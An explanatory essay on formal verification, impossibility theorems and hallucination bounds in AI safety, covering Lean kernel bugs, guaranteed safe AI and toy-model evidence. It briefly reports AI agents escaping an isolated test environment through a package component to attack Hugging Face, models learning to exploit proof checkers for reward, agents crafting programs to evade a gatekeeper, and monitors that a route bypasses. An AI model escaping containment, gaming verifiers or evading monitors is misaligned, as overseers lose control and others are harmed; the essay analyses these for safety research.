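def Chatbot := String → String   -- takes a prompt, returns a reply

def Safe (harm : String → Nat) (bot : Chatbot) : Prop :=
  ∀ prompt, ∃ limit, harm (bot prompt) ≤ limit

theorem every_chatbot_is_safe (harm : String → Nat) (bot : Chatbot) :
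    Safe harm bot :=
  fun prompt => ⟨harm (bot prompt), Nat.le_refl _⟩
```

Here `harm` stands for any function that scores a reply as 0, 1, 2 and so on. The definition of `Safe` allows each prompt its own limit on harm, because "there exists a limit" comes after "for every prompt". No single limit has to hold for all prompts. The proof takes a prompt, sets the limit to the reply's harm score, and uses the library's proof that a number is at most equal to itself. The theorem is correct, but it also holds for a chatbot that threatens all its users.

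Putting `∃ limit` before `∀ prompt` would require one limit for all prompts. The property is still trivial if scores stop at 100, since the limit can be 100. Fixing the limit at 10 gives a property that some chatbots lack, but only if `harm` is a sensible measure. If `harm` gives every reply a score of zero, every chatbot still counts as safe.

### What a safety proof depends on

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, ask what would be left to worry about if engineers did prove a system safe. They write $\mathrm{Viol}(P,x,s)$ for the statement that program $P$, after running on input $x$ for $s$ steps, has broken the safety rule. Safety is then

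$$\mathrm{Safe}(P) := \forall x\,\forall s\;\neg\,\mathrm{Viol}(P,x,s).$$

Tests cover only some of the inputs. A proof can cover all of them by means of an invariant, a property that holds at the start, survives every step and rules out a violation. Suppose a purchasing program starts with \$100 and pays a bill only if the balance covers it. The balance isn't negative at the start, and no payment can make it negative, so the program never overdraws the account, whatever bills arrive and however many. (No procedure can decide for every program whether it is safe, but this doesn't prevent a proof for a particular one.)

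Kang and Kim list four conditions that such a proof needs but does not establish:

- The verifier is sound, meaning that it accepts only valid proofs.
- The underlying theory is consistent, so that it doesn't prove contradictions.
- The mathematical definitions are adequate. If "overdrawn" ignores cheques that haven't cleared, the theorem is true but isn't what the account holder wanted.
- The model matches the deployed system. If the bank charges a monthly fee that the model leaves out, the account can go below zero although the proof is valid.

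Consistency is enough in the second condition because running the program would reveal any counterexample to the safety statement. If the theory proved the account safe but some list of bills would overdraw it, a record of the program running on that list would amount to a proof, in the same theory, that the overdraft happens. The theory would then contradict itself. Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so this condition always rests on something outside the proof. It is still the least worrying of the four, because every proof in Lean shares the same theory and a contradiction in it would do serious harm well beyond AI safety.

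The last two conditions closely resemble the measurement premise and the bridge premise. Kang and Kim point out that the last one doesn't apply to pure mathematics, because objects like the Riemann zeta function aren't deployed.

### Bugs in Lean's kernel

Anything follows from a contradiction, so a bug in a proof checker that lets someone prove the statement `False` lets them prove every statement, including that a given chatbot is safe. Lean's developers fixed several such bugs in the second half of 2026.

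According to the notes for Lean 4.32.1, published on 22 July (Lean, 2026), Patrick Hulin found the first of these bugs with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could exploit it only by running in the same process as the kernel, where it already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug didn't affect comparator, the tool the developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

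Lean (2026), in the notes for version 4.32.2 six days later, credits Ramana Kumar with discovering the next bug. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes an account of how Kumar had published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous conjecture about whole numbers. The "disproof" had no gaps marked "sorry" but exploited the bug.

The notes for version 4.34.0, published by Lean (2026) on 14 September, describe three more routes to `False`. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported all three after using the company's internal models to look for them. In one, the kernel's result for a query could depend on earlier queries. In another, the kernel skipped a check on an ill-formed term, and nanoda, an independent checker, accepted the same bogus proof. In the third, a counter overflowed on machines with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. The counter was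 in the runtime, the software that Lean programs need in order to run, so trusting a Lean proof means trusting the runtime as well as the kernel.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) gives another example of a fault outside the kernel. A bug in a function that cuts up strings of text caused Lean 4.33.1 to display its usual check marks beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem.

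According to the 4.34.0 notes, the three bugs described there need a deliberately constructed input, so a mathematician is very unlikely to trigger one by accident. But under Lean's guide to validating proofs, unreviewed AI-generated proofs count as potentially malicious. This is sensible because a model rewarded for every accepted proof may learn to exploit the checker. In the guide's strictest procedure, the user writes the statement in a separate file, and the comparator tool confirms that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement. Anyone relying on the result must still trust the logic, the kernel and the person who wrote the statement, among other things.

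These bugs hardly matter to somebody who wants to apply a toy model's theorem to a chatbot. Suppose a reader is 97% sure that a proof on paper is correct and 50% sure that the chatbot meets the theorem's assumptions. If the two doubts are independent, the probability that the proof is correct and applies to the chatbot is 48.5%. Checking the proof in Lean might raise the 97% to 99.9%, which would raise the combined probability to just under 50%.

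### When the model leaves something out

In July 2026, agents based on an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of an isolated test environment, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment. The agents got out through the component that supplied software packages, the only one with limited access to the internet. According to Kang and Kim, the tests treated this component only as a way to fetch packages, but the deployed version could do more. They argue that a safety proof based on the same assumption would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped.

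Nobody had such a proof, so the breach isn't an example of verification failing. Engineers who attempted one might have changed their picture of the component, because they would have had to write down everything it could do, and a reviewer could have compared that list with the real software. But the proof itself would not have required that comparison.

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a Claude agent ran more than 105 million randomized tests on a verified compression program. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find two bugs elsewhere, one in a part of the program that nobody had verified and one in Lean's runtime, which the proofs assume to be correct. This is strong evidence that verification works, but a user of the program also depends on the parts without proofs.

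### A utility theorem as a foundation for alignment

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem about choices under risk. It concerns lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. Write $p \succsim q$ if an agent likes lottery $p$ at least as much as $q$, and $p \succ q$ if the agent strictly prefers $p$. The theorem has four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, $p \succsim q$ or $q \succsim p$.
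- Transitivity: if $p \succsim q$ and $q \succsim r$, then $p \succsim r$.
- Continuity: if $p \succ q \succ r$, then some mixture of $p$ and $r$ is better than $q$, and some other mixture is worse.
- Independence: if $p \succ q$, then mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportion doesn't change the preference.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a function $u$, the agent's utility, such that

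$$p \succsim q \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \sum_x p(x)\,u(x) \;\geq\; \sum_x q(x)\,u(x).$$

Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, proves this theorem in Lean and presents the result as a "rigorous foundation" for applications that include AI alignment. Li writes that turning the axioms into executable code lets people build systems that provably adhere to principles of rational choice. Lean's kernel checked only that the utility function follows from the axioms as Li wrote them, and one of those axioms contains a mistake.

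Li's continuity axiom applies whenever $p \succsim q \succsim r$ and $p \succ r$. It then demands weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ strictly between 0 and 1 such that

$$\alpha p + (1-\alpha) r \;\succ\; q \;\succ\; \beta p + (1-\beta) r .$$

The usual version of the axiom requires $q$ to be strictly worse than $p$, but here $q$ may be $p$ itself. Let $p$ be a holiday for certain and $r$ be nothing, and suppose the agent prefers the holiday. With $q = p$, the axiom requires some gamble between the holiday and nothing to be better than the certain holiday, but independence implies that every such gamble is worse. The same argument applies to any strict preference, so the only preferences that satisfy Li's axioms are indifference between all lotteries, which any constant utility function represents.

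The kernel correctly accepted the proof, because the conclusion follows from the premises. But the theorem as printed doesn't apply to someone who prefers a holiday to nothing, or to an AI system with goals. Requiring strict preferences in the continuity axiom fixes the problem, and the classical theorem was never in doubt. Li expected formalization to bring greater precision at boundaries, but this mistake is in a boundary case, and checking the proof by machine couldn't reveal it.

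Even with the axiom repaired, the theorem applies to a language model only if the model's choices satisfy the axioms. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) notes that the architecture doesn't guarantee this, so researchers have to test it. The paper measures completeness as the probability that a model picks one of the options offered rather than writing something else. Because the softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, this measure can't reach 100% at a positive temperature unless the software blocks the other tokens.

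Researchers also have to decide what counts as a preference. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) explains that a model's choice is a probability distribution over the alternatives, so researchers need a standard for how much of the probability must favor an option. The obvious standard, a majority, can mislead because it can produce a cycle even when every ranking the model uses is transitive. Suppose that each time a model answers, it is equally likely to use the ranking ABC, BCA or CAB. It then picks A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A.

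With these caveats, the measurements show that models partly satisfy the axioms and that their compliance has been improving. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to compare pairs from a set of 500 outcomes and found that larger models were more decisive and violated transitivity less often. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested all four axioms and found that models complied consistently more if they reasoned before answering. Those that didn't often failed basic requirements.

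Tak and colleagues also told a reasoning model to feel certain emotions. Its compliance with the axioms fell only modestly, but its choices changed a great deal, and when told to be afraid it almost never gambled. If the axioms hold separately under each prompt, the theorem gives a separate utility function for each prompt, and a company that has measured one of them knows little about the others. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, reports a similar finding by Wen (2025) that expert personas made models' spending decisions much less consistent with any single utility function. Andrews also notes that continuity places no constraint on choices among a finite set of options. A model could fail every mixture that researchers try and still satisfy the axiom for a mixture they haven't tried.

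Even satisfying all four axioms would show very little about an AI system's alignment. A system that always preferred the lottery with the higher expected number of people harmed would satisfy them perfectly. Andrews notes that a model can satisfy a stronger set of axioms and still have terrible beliefs and goals, and adds that the larger models studied in *Utility Engineering* largely satisfied the axioms but sometimes had unappealing goals. The theorem gives researchers a precise way to describe a coherent system's goals, but no reason to expect those goals to be good.

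### Auditing the statement

Mistakes like the one in Li's continuity axiom are common when people or language models translate mathematics into Lean. In *SAGE*, Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026) gave 300 competition problems to a model trained for this task. On a single attempt, it produced a statement that both compiled and matched the problem 26.7% of the time. Their own system, which checks each draft's meaning as well as its syntax, succeeded 50.3% of the time. The failures include drafts that didn't compile, so the failure rates overstate how often a draft compiled but misstated the problem, which is the kind of error Lean doesn't flag.

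*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) shows how to deal with the problem in a large project. MIP\* = RE is a theorem about a referee who questions two provers that share quantum entanglement. It implies that the provers could convince the referee of any fact that an unlimited computer search would eventually confirm, such as that a given program stops. AI agents under human supervision formalized one of the main ingredients of its proof in 63 days, writing all 126,367 lines of Lean.

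Several early statements compiled without making the intended claim. One was meant to prove an equation, but the draft defined the left side as the right side. Another assumed the existence of the object it was supposed to construct. On 29 April the project had only one explicit "sorry" left, which made it look nearly finished, but 114 of its 283 target declarations were not yet fully formalized. Restoring the intended statements raised the number of sorries to ten, and the agents closed the last one on 23 May.

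An author of the original mathematical paper then checked the top-level statements against the published version, and the whole team reviewed the definitions they depend on, down to Lean's primitives. This divides the work efficiently, because the kernel checks the long proofs and the expert reads the much shorter part that the kernel can't check. The formalization also corrected the published paper, whose theorem needed two changes to its side conditions and whose proof contained several wrong error bounds.

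Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, propose that researchers who prove suitable theorems about toy models should increasingly supply a Lean proof too. Their own toy model is the tree tensor network, which combines its inputs in stages along the branches of a tree. Gradient descent trains the network by repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce the error, and it can get stuck at a local minimum, where no small adjustment helps even if a larger one would. Furman and colleagues prove that, for any target the network can represent exactly, every local minimum is a global one if its weights are as small as possible for the function they compute. Some targets are still very hard for gradient descent to learn, such as whether an unknown subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. Furman and colleagues suggest that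 this difficulty comes from very flat regions, where changing the weights barely changes the error, rather than from local minima.

They had language models write the Lean proofs of the two main theorems. They put the theorem statements in a separate file for comparator and reviewed that file themselves. The work exposed a gap in their written proof, which did not cover a target that is zero everywhere.

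Certificates like this also help with robustness analysis. Furman and colleagues point out that a shared library of definitions lets people compare the assumptions of different results directly. Anyone can also delete an assumption and rerun the kernel. If the kernel still accepts the proof, the theorem holds without that assumption, but a rejection shows only that this particular proof needs it.

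Furman and colleagues acknowledge that whether a toy model's assumptions capture the phenomena of interest "remains an empirical question", which the certificate doesn't cover. Their title claims only that a benign landscape *can* coexist with hard targets. The tensor network proves this by example, so the claim needs no bridge premise. The claim that language models have no bad local minima would need one, and that premise looks hard to support. Furman and colleagues show that bad local minima can appear when one relaxes their conditions. One condition is squared-error loss, whereas language models normally train on the log-probability of the next token.

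### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the most ambitious plan for using proofs in AI safety. It proposes that an AI system come with three things: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

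The plan is attractive because a proof covers situations that no tester thought of. A proof can also be about what an AI system produces, such as a plan or software, so nobody has to understand the billions of weights behind it. Kang and Kim point out that engineers have already verified an operating system's core and a compiler this way. The effort of writing proofs used to be a strong objection, but that objection is much weaker now that AI agents can write 126,367 lines in 63 days.

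The harder objection concerns the world model. A formal system defines what its symbols represent in the real world, so, as Kang and Kim observe, no derivation within the system can show that this correspondence is wrong. Likewise, in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, Gopinath (2026) proves in Lean that if each part of a hierarchy of components meets certain local conditions, the whole meets its specification, but acknowledges that using the result requires a further proof that the real software and its external effects correspond to the model.

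Suppose a proof shows that, if the world model is correct, the chance of a disaster in the next year is at most one in a million. If there is a 2% chance that the model omits something important, the proof supports only about 98% confidence that no disaster will happen. Improving the bound to one in a billion would make no noticeable difference, while halving the chance of an important omission would raise that confidence to about 99%.

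Whether engineers can prove that an AI agent has a property depends on what they would have to model. To prove that it never emails anyone outside a company, they need a model of the company's software, which is difficult but feasible to build. They would need a mathematical model of customers to prove that it never talks one into a harmful decision, and no one has a model of customers that could support a proof.

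The specification can also go wrong. Gopinath notes that if it only forbids things, a system that refuses every useful task satisfies it. Gopinath therefore adds a lower bound to the usual upper one,

$$L_{\min} \subseteq L_{\text{system}} \subseteq L_{\max} ,$$

where $L_{\min}$ contains the behaviors the system must be capable of and $L_{\max}$ the ones it is allowed.

Defenders of the plan can reply that a world model doesn't have to predict everything. The proof about the purchasing program covered any sequence of bills, so there was no need to predict which ones would arrive. Engineers could similarly allow for unknown bank fees of up to \$20 a month, provided that the program always keeps enough in reserve. The program would then sometimes refuse to pay a bill that it could have afforded, and somebody would still have to think of fees in the first place. A monitor could also compare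 the model's predictions with what happens and stop the system when they disagree. This would catch an unexpected fee while there is still money in the account, but it wouldn't help if the first sign of an error in the world model were the disaster itself.

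## Impossibility theorems and the scope of "every" and "some"

Proving programs safe one at a time is slow, so engineers would like a tool that reads any program an AI agent writes and always reports correctly whether it is safe. A theorem Alan Turing proved in 1936 implies that no such tool can exist. Engineers can still prove some programs safe individually, so the theorem doesn't justify some AI writers' much stronger conclusion that nobody can ever show an AI system to be safe.

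### From the halting problem to safety

Some programs stop and others run forever. Suppose a checker $D$ could take any program and any input and always determine correctly whether the program stops on that input. Then anyone could write a program $G$ that reads the code of a program, uses $D$ to check whether that program stops when given its own code, and does the opposite. If $D$ returns yes, $G$ runs forever, and if $D$ returns no, $G$ stops. When $G$ is given its own code, whatever $D$ returns about $G$ is wrong, so $D$ can't exist. Problems like this, for which no procedure gives the right answer in every case, are called undecidable.

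The result extends to safety through a reduction, which turns every question about whether a program stops into a question about whether a program is safe. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper who reads programs written by an AI assistant and must refuse any that would open a safe. For any program $M$ and input $w$, one can write a new program that runs $M$ on $w$ internally and opens the safe if $M$ ever stops. The new program is safe exactly when $M$ runs forever. A tool that sorted all programs into safe and unsafe would therefore solve the halting problem.

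Unsafe programs are easier to identify than safe ones. A gatekeeper can confirm that a program is unsafe by running it in isolation until it tries to open the safe, but a program that hasn't done so yet may do so at the next step. Pérez-Acle proves that no rulebook with mechanically checkable evidence can certify all the safe programs without also certifying an unsafe one. For any rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program, there is a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety under that rulebook and opens the safe if it finds one. The rulebook can't certify this program, because the program would then find the certificate and open the safe. The program therefore searches forever without opening the safe, so it is a safe program that the rulebook doesn't certify.

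Every correct rulebook therefore misses at least one safe program, but no single safe program is missed by all of them, because a correct rulebook could list just that program. If we know that a rulebook is correct, the argument in the previous paragraph even proves that the program it misses is safe.

### What undecidability leaves open

Undecidability doesn't imply that a particular program is unsafe, or that nobody can prove it safe. The purchasing program that pays a bill only if the balance covers it has a very short safety proof. Kang and Kim compare this with mathematics, where people prove theorems even though no procedure can decide for every statement whether it has a proof.

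Some programs are hard to judge, though. One of Pérez-Acle's examples checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. No counterexample exists below $4 \times 10^{18}$, so the program would pass any practical test.

To see how often a gatekeeper might meet a difficult program, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs with 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for eight steps missed 30% of the unsafe ones among the longest programs, but running it for 128 steps caught every unsafe program in the sample. But AI agents don't write random instructions, and an agent trying to get past the gatekeeper could write a difficult program on purpose, so the worst case matters for security.

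Kang and Kim consider a system in which a language model proposes ways to break a program, a checker tries each one, and a rule determines when to give up. They prove that, however good the model is, the system will give up on infinitely many unsafe programs. The theorem doesn't give the share of unsafe programs that the system misses, which could be large or tiny.

### Undecidability and alignment

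In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They reply that engineers don't have to start with an arbitrary model and can build one from operations already proved aligned. They also want a guarantee that the model always stops. The 2025 version in *Scientific Reports* is titled *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of AI alignment*.

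Safety is undecidable even for programs that always halt. Consider a program that takes a number $n$, runs $M$ on $w$ for $n$ steps, and opens the safe if $M$ has stopped by then. It always halts, but it is safe on every input exactly when $M$ never stops on $w$, so deciding whether it is safe would solve the halting problem. Limiting the length of the inputs as well makes safety decidable, and Pérez-Acle notes that Melo and colleagues study architectures with such a limit. Building a program from proven parts can also work, but only if combining them preserves the property. Two programs that each spend at most \$60 are both safe for an account with \$100, but together they can overdraw it.

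The halting theorem rules out a method that can predict the outcome of every program, but a computer can still predict the outcomes of some. For example, it can easily predict the outcome of a program that prints 7 and stops. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) is therefore wrong to infer from the halting problem that computers are "inherently incapable of predicting the outcome of their algorithms before executing them".

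*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) uses other theorems to argue that perfect safety through machine learning is "logically impossible". One of them holds that checking a model's safety is coNP-complete, so no method can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This result concerns the hardest cases, and a developer can try to design a model that is easier to check.

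Yao also argues that safe models have measure zero among all possible models, so finding one is like trying to hit an infinitely thin target. But networks with at least one weight of exactly zero also have measure zero, and anyone can make one by setting a weight to zero. Developers don't pick a model's weights at random, so having measure zero would not by itself make safe models hard to find.

Yao leaves developers three options: limit capability, accept some risk, or find approaches that don't rely on verifying behavior against a specification. Kang and Kim instead recommend designing a system from the start so that a safety proof exists before anyone deploys it.

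### Real computers have finite memory

The halting theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because it assumes unlimited memory. A computer with $n$ bits of memory has at most $2^n$ states. If it receives no new input, it must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself from then on. Checking every state it can reach would therefore settle whether it is safe.

Kang and Kim accept this but reply that nobody could carry out the check. Just 300 bits, less than a 40-letter sentence takes up, allow about $2 \times 10^{90}$ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. They argue that for a defender this is no different in practice from infinitely many states.

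The reply rules out exhaustive checking, but a cleverer checker might not need to visit the states one by one. Pérez-Acle addresses this with a theorem about time limits. If a program may run for at most $T$ steps, running it shows whether it opens the safe in that time. If a checker always answered much sooner, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts before time runs out. A checker that is always right must therefore spend roughly $T$ steps on some programs. For programs with $m$ bits of memory, the relevant limit is $2^m$ steps.

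The finite-memory objection is therefore correct but gains little, since "no checker is always right" becomes "no fast checker is always right". The new theorem is still about all programs, however, and doesn't prevent a quick proof for a particular one. If the purchasing program stores its balance in 64 bits, there are about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possible balances, and its short proof covers all of them. (Applying that proof to the real account still depends on the four conditions that Kang and Kim list.)

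### "Every model errs on some input"

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats the correct answers as a function $f$ that gives each prompt exactly one answer, and defines a model as hallucinating if it ever gives a different one. The paper proves that for every computable model there is a computable $f$ such that the model is wrong about infinitely many prompts, however many examples of $f$ it has trained on.

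The proof resembles the one for the halting problem. List the prompts as $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$ and call the model $h_k$ after it has trained on $k$ examples. For each $i$, let the correct answer to $s_i$ be some string that none of $h_0, \ldots, h_i$ gives. Then $h_k$ is wrong about $s_k$ and every later prompt.

The proof defines the correct answers so that they disagree with the model's. If the model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, "Paris" may be wrong in the world that $f$ describes. Xu and colleagues note in a footnote that $f$ differs from model to model. To apply the theorem to chatbots, they assume that their formal world "is a part of the real world". This bridge premise is doubtful because France's capital doesn't depend on what a chatbot answers.

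A related result holds for real questions. Suppose people ask chatbots whether particular programs halt. The correct answers are the same for every chatbot, and any chatbot that always answers yes or no must be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, someone could add a list of corrections and solve the halting problem, which is impossible. But a chatbot can avoid these errors by answering "I don't know". Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never answers doesn't hallucinate, and that their theorem doesn't cover models that get extra information from tools such as search engines.

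### Infinitely many errors, once in a billion queries

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, first strengthen the negative result by proving that a single assignment of acceptable answers makes every computable model wrong about infinitely many prompts. They then prove a positive theorem with the quantifiers in a different order. There is a training method such that, for every distribution of prompts and every error rate above zero, some amount of training data is enough to bring the model's error rate below that level with high probability, whatever the acceptable answers are.

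Both theorems can be true because infinitely many prompts can have a very small total probability. Suppose users ask the first prompt on an endless list half the time, the second a quarter of the time, the third an eighth of the time, and so on. A model is right about the first 30 prompts and wrong about all the rest. It is wrong about infinitely many prompts, but the chance that a query is one of them is

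$$\frac{1}{2^{31}} + \frac{1}{2^{32}} + \cdots = \frac{1}{2^{30}} ,$$

or about one in a billion. If the model learns ten more answers, its error rate falls to about one in a trillion, although it is still wrong about infinitely many prompts. The existence of an error, like the existence of a prompt that can reach some output, doesn't tell us how often users will encounter it.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) nevertheless concludes from a proof like Xu's that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". This doesn't follow, because the proof is consistent with a model that errs only once in a billion queries.

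The positive theorem doesn't show that real chatbots rarely err, either. It assumes that users' prompts follow the same distribution as the training prompts and that every training answer is acceptable. The training method in the proof memorizes questions with their answers and returns a blank for anything else. For questions of up to 20 characters from a 27-character alphabet, the proof requires more than $10^{30}$ examples. Suzuki and colleagues show that no method can do much better in the worst case without further assumptions about language. They don't recommend the method, and use the theorem only to argue that proofs like Xu's can't explain the hallucinations that users see.

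### Theorems about error rates

Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that any model that gives every string a positive probability will produce a false one with some probability. This matters little if the probability is tiny, so they derived a bound on the rate. The bound concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule determines. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of the publication year of *The Shining*. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to err on arithmetic, or on facts that appear several times in its training data. They also warn against concluding from their bound that hallucination is inevitable.

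Kalai and colleagues later extended this bound to models that answer prompts and can abstain. They assume that each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a set of possibilities. For every training method, with a probability of at least 99% over the choice of facts and of $N$ training examples,

$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta .$$

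Here $\mathrm{sr}$ is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by $N$. $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and $\delta$ is the miscalibration. For birthdays, $|\mathcal{E}|$ is 364. If $\mathrm{sr}$ is 20% and $\delta$ is zero, the bound implies an error rate of at least 7.7% with a million examples and at least 18% with 100 million. It approaches the 20% rule of thumb as the data set grows.

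This bound is also compatible with an error rate of one in a billion. If a billion training examples came from the endless list of prompts, nearly all of them would repeat the first few prompts, and typically only one or two prompts would appear exactly once. That would make $\mathrm{sr}$ about one in a billion and the right-hand side negative. The bound is much higher for obscure people's birthdays because many of those birthdays appear only once. An unavoidable error can be rare or common, depending on what people ask and what the training data contain.

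The bound alone is not enough to forecast a particular model's error rate. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) treated an earlier version of the bound as an equation and found that the coefficients varied considerably with the model and the data. It therefore uses the bound only to describe the general relationship between rare facts, miscalibration and hallucination.

Kalai and colleagues also prove that, for any probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, some guess has a higher expected score than abstaining on a test with all-or-nothing marks. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

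"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that tests state a confidence threshold $t$, give one point for a correct answer and zero for declining, and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 80% sure can expect $0.8 - 0.2 \times 9 = -1$ point from answering, so it does better to decline.

### Current hallucination rates

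Some tests already penalize mistakes more than abstentions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* has 6,000 questions in six fields, and its main score deducts points for wrong answers but not for refusals. The test also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, including those it declines. Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Argon as the lowest at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. If a model answered 60% of the questions correctly, a hallucination rate of 4% would mean wrong answers to 1.6% of all questions.

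Earlier in 2026, the lowest hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis reported was 17%. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which announced the test, reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The test has changed since, so these figures don't measure progress exactly, but models have clearly become better at declining to answer.

A low rate doesn't mean that a model knows much. A model that always declines to answer would score 0%. On another version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis ranked MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, first with 1%.

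"Every" and "some" also make a large difference when a test repeats the same question. Google DeepMind released such a test, Humanity's First Exam, in November 2026. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right every time on 92.4% of the groups of easy questions. When one correct answer was enough, the top twelve models all scored at least 99.3%.

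Neither score gives the error rate on a single attempt. If a test repeated a question 100 times, a model that was wrong once in a thousand attempts would have only a 90% chance of being right every time.

### What an impossibility theorem justifies

An impossibility theorem is a good reason to stop looking for a universal method. Suppose a company advertises a tool that predicts whether any program will do something forbidden within any given time limit, and promises that the tool is always right and always much faster than running the program. A customer can reject this claim without testing the tool or assuming anything about how typical programs behave, because the claim covers every program.

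The theorem also suggests asking which of its assumptions a useful system could escape. Pérez-Acle points out that a gatekeeper doesn't have to classify every program. It is enough to have a checkable list that contains every program the gatekeeper is obliged to admit and none that it must refuse. Many systems already give up one of the demands that make a perfect method impossible:

| System | Demand it gives up | Cost |
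|---|---|---|
| eBPF, which lets small programs run in the core of an operating system | Approving every safe program | It rejects some safe programs |
| Ethereum's "gas" limit on computation | Letting programs run indefinitely | Some useful programs run out of gas |
| Proof-carrying code | Finding the safety proof itself | Programmers must supply the proof |
| A monitor that blocks forbidden actions | Judging a program before it runs | The monitor must cover every route to a forbidden action |
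| A chatbot that declines when unsure | Answering every question | It declines some questions it would have got right |

Kang and Kim note that using a monitor replaces a question about the program with the question of whether every route out passes through the monitor. In the Hugging Face breach, one route bypassed the monitor. If there are few enough routes to list, engineers can check each one.

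## Tests that make a toy result count as evidence

An impossibility theorem can refute a claim about every program without anyone running one. But using a toy model to support a prediction about trained networks requires measuring those networks, and many measurements would give the same result whether or not the toy model is right.

A discriminating test would probably come out differently if the toy were wrong. Before measuring, the researcher derives a prediction from the toy that differs from those of rival accounts. The prediction may be a number, such as the curvature at which training becomes unstable, or a boundary condition, meaning a circumstance in which the effect should appear or vanish. As in the Bayesian example, the toy's success is strong evidence only if it was unlikely under the alternative. Farid's main check of the escape law for repetition loops was weak by this standard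 because the escape probabilities came from the same softmax formula as the law.

Modellers who derive a prediction before seeing the measurement can't adjust the toy model to fit it. But a measurement they already knew about can still be good evidence if nothing in the toy model can be adjusted.

### The edge of stability

Gradient descent changes each weight by the slope of the loss times a step size $\eta$. Suppose there is one weight $x$ and the loss is $\tfrac12 a x^2$, where $a$ is the curvature. The slope is $ax$, so

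$$x_{t+1} = (1-\eta a)\,x_t .$$

The weight diverges if the curvature $a$ exceeds $2/\eta$, because the factor $1 - \eta a$ is then below −1. With a curvature of 20, a step size of 0.09 gives a factor of −0.8, and 20 steps shrink the error to about 1% of its starting value. A step size of 0.11 gives −1.2, and after 20 steps the error is 38 times its starting value.

A network's loss curves by different amounts in different directions, and the largest of these curvatures is its sharpness. The quadratic predicts that training will work while the sharpness stays below $2/\eta$ and diverge above it. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained a small image classifier on 5,000 pictures, using all of them at every step, with $\eta = 0.01$, which puts the threshold at 200. The sharpness climbed to 200, and the weights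 began to swing back and forth in the sharpest direction with growing amplitude, as the quadratic predicts. About 215 steps later the loss spiked. It then resumed falling, unevenly, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200.

Cohen and colleagues tested whether the threshold had made the sharpness level off, or whether the cause was something unrelated, such as the network having nearly finished learning. They cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 in the middle of a run. The sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped at the new threshold of 300.

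They also tried momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. On a quadratic, the two standard kinds of momentum move the threshold in different ways. For a momentum parameter $m$, the thresholds are

$$\frac{2+2m}{\eta}\ \ \text{(Polyak)}, \qquad \frac{2+2m}{\eta\,(1+2m)}\ \ \text{(Nesterov)} .$$

With $\eta = 0.01$ and $m = 0.9$, the formulas give 380 and about 136, compared with 200 for plain gradient descent. In every setting tested, the sharpness rose to the value given by the appropriate formula and stayed there. It's hard to see how an account that ignored the quadratic could predict all these values.

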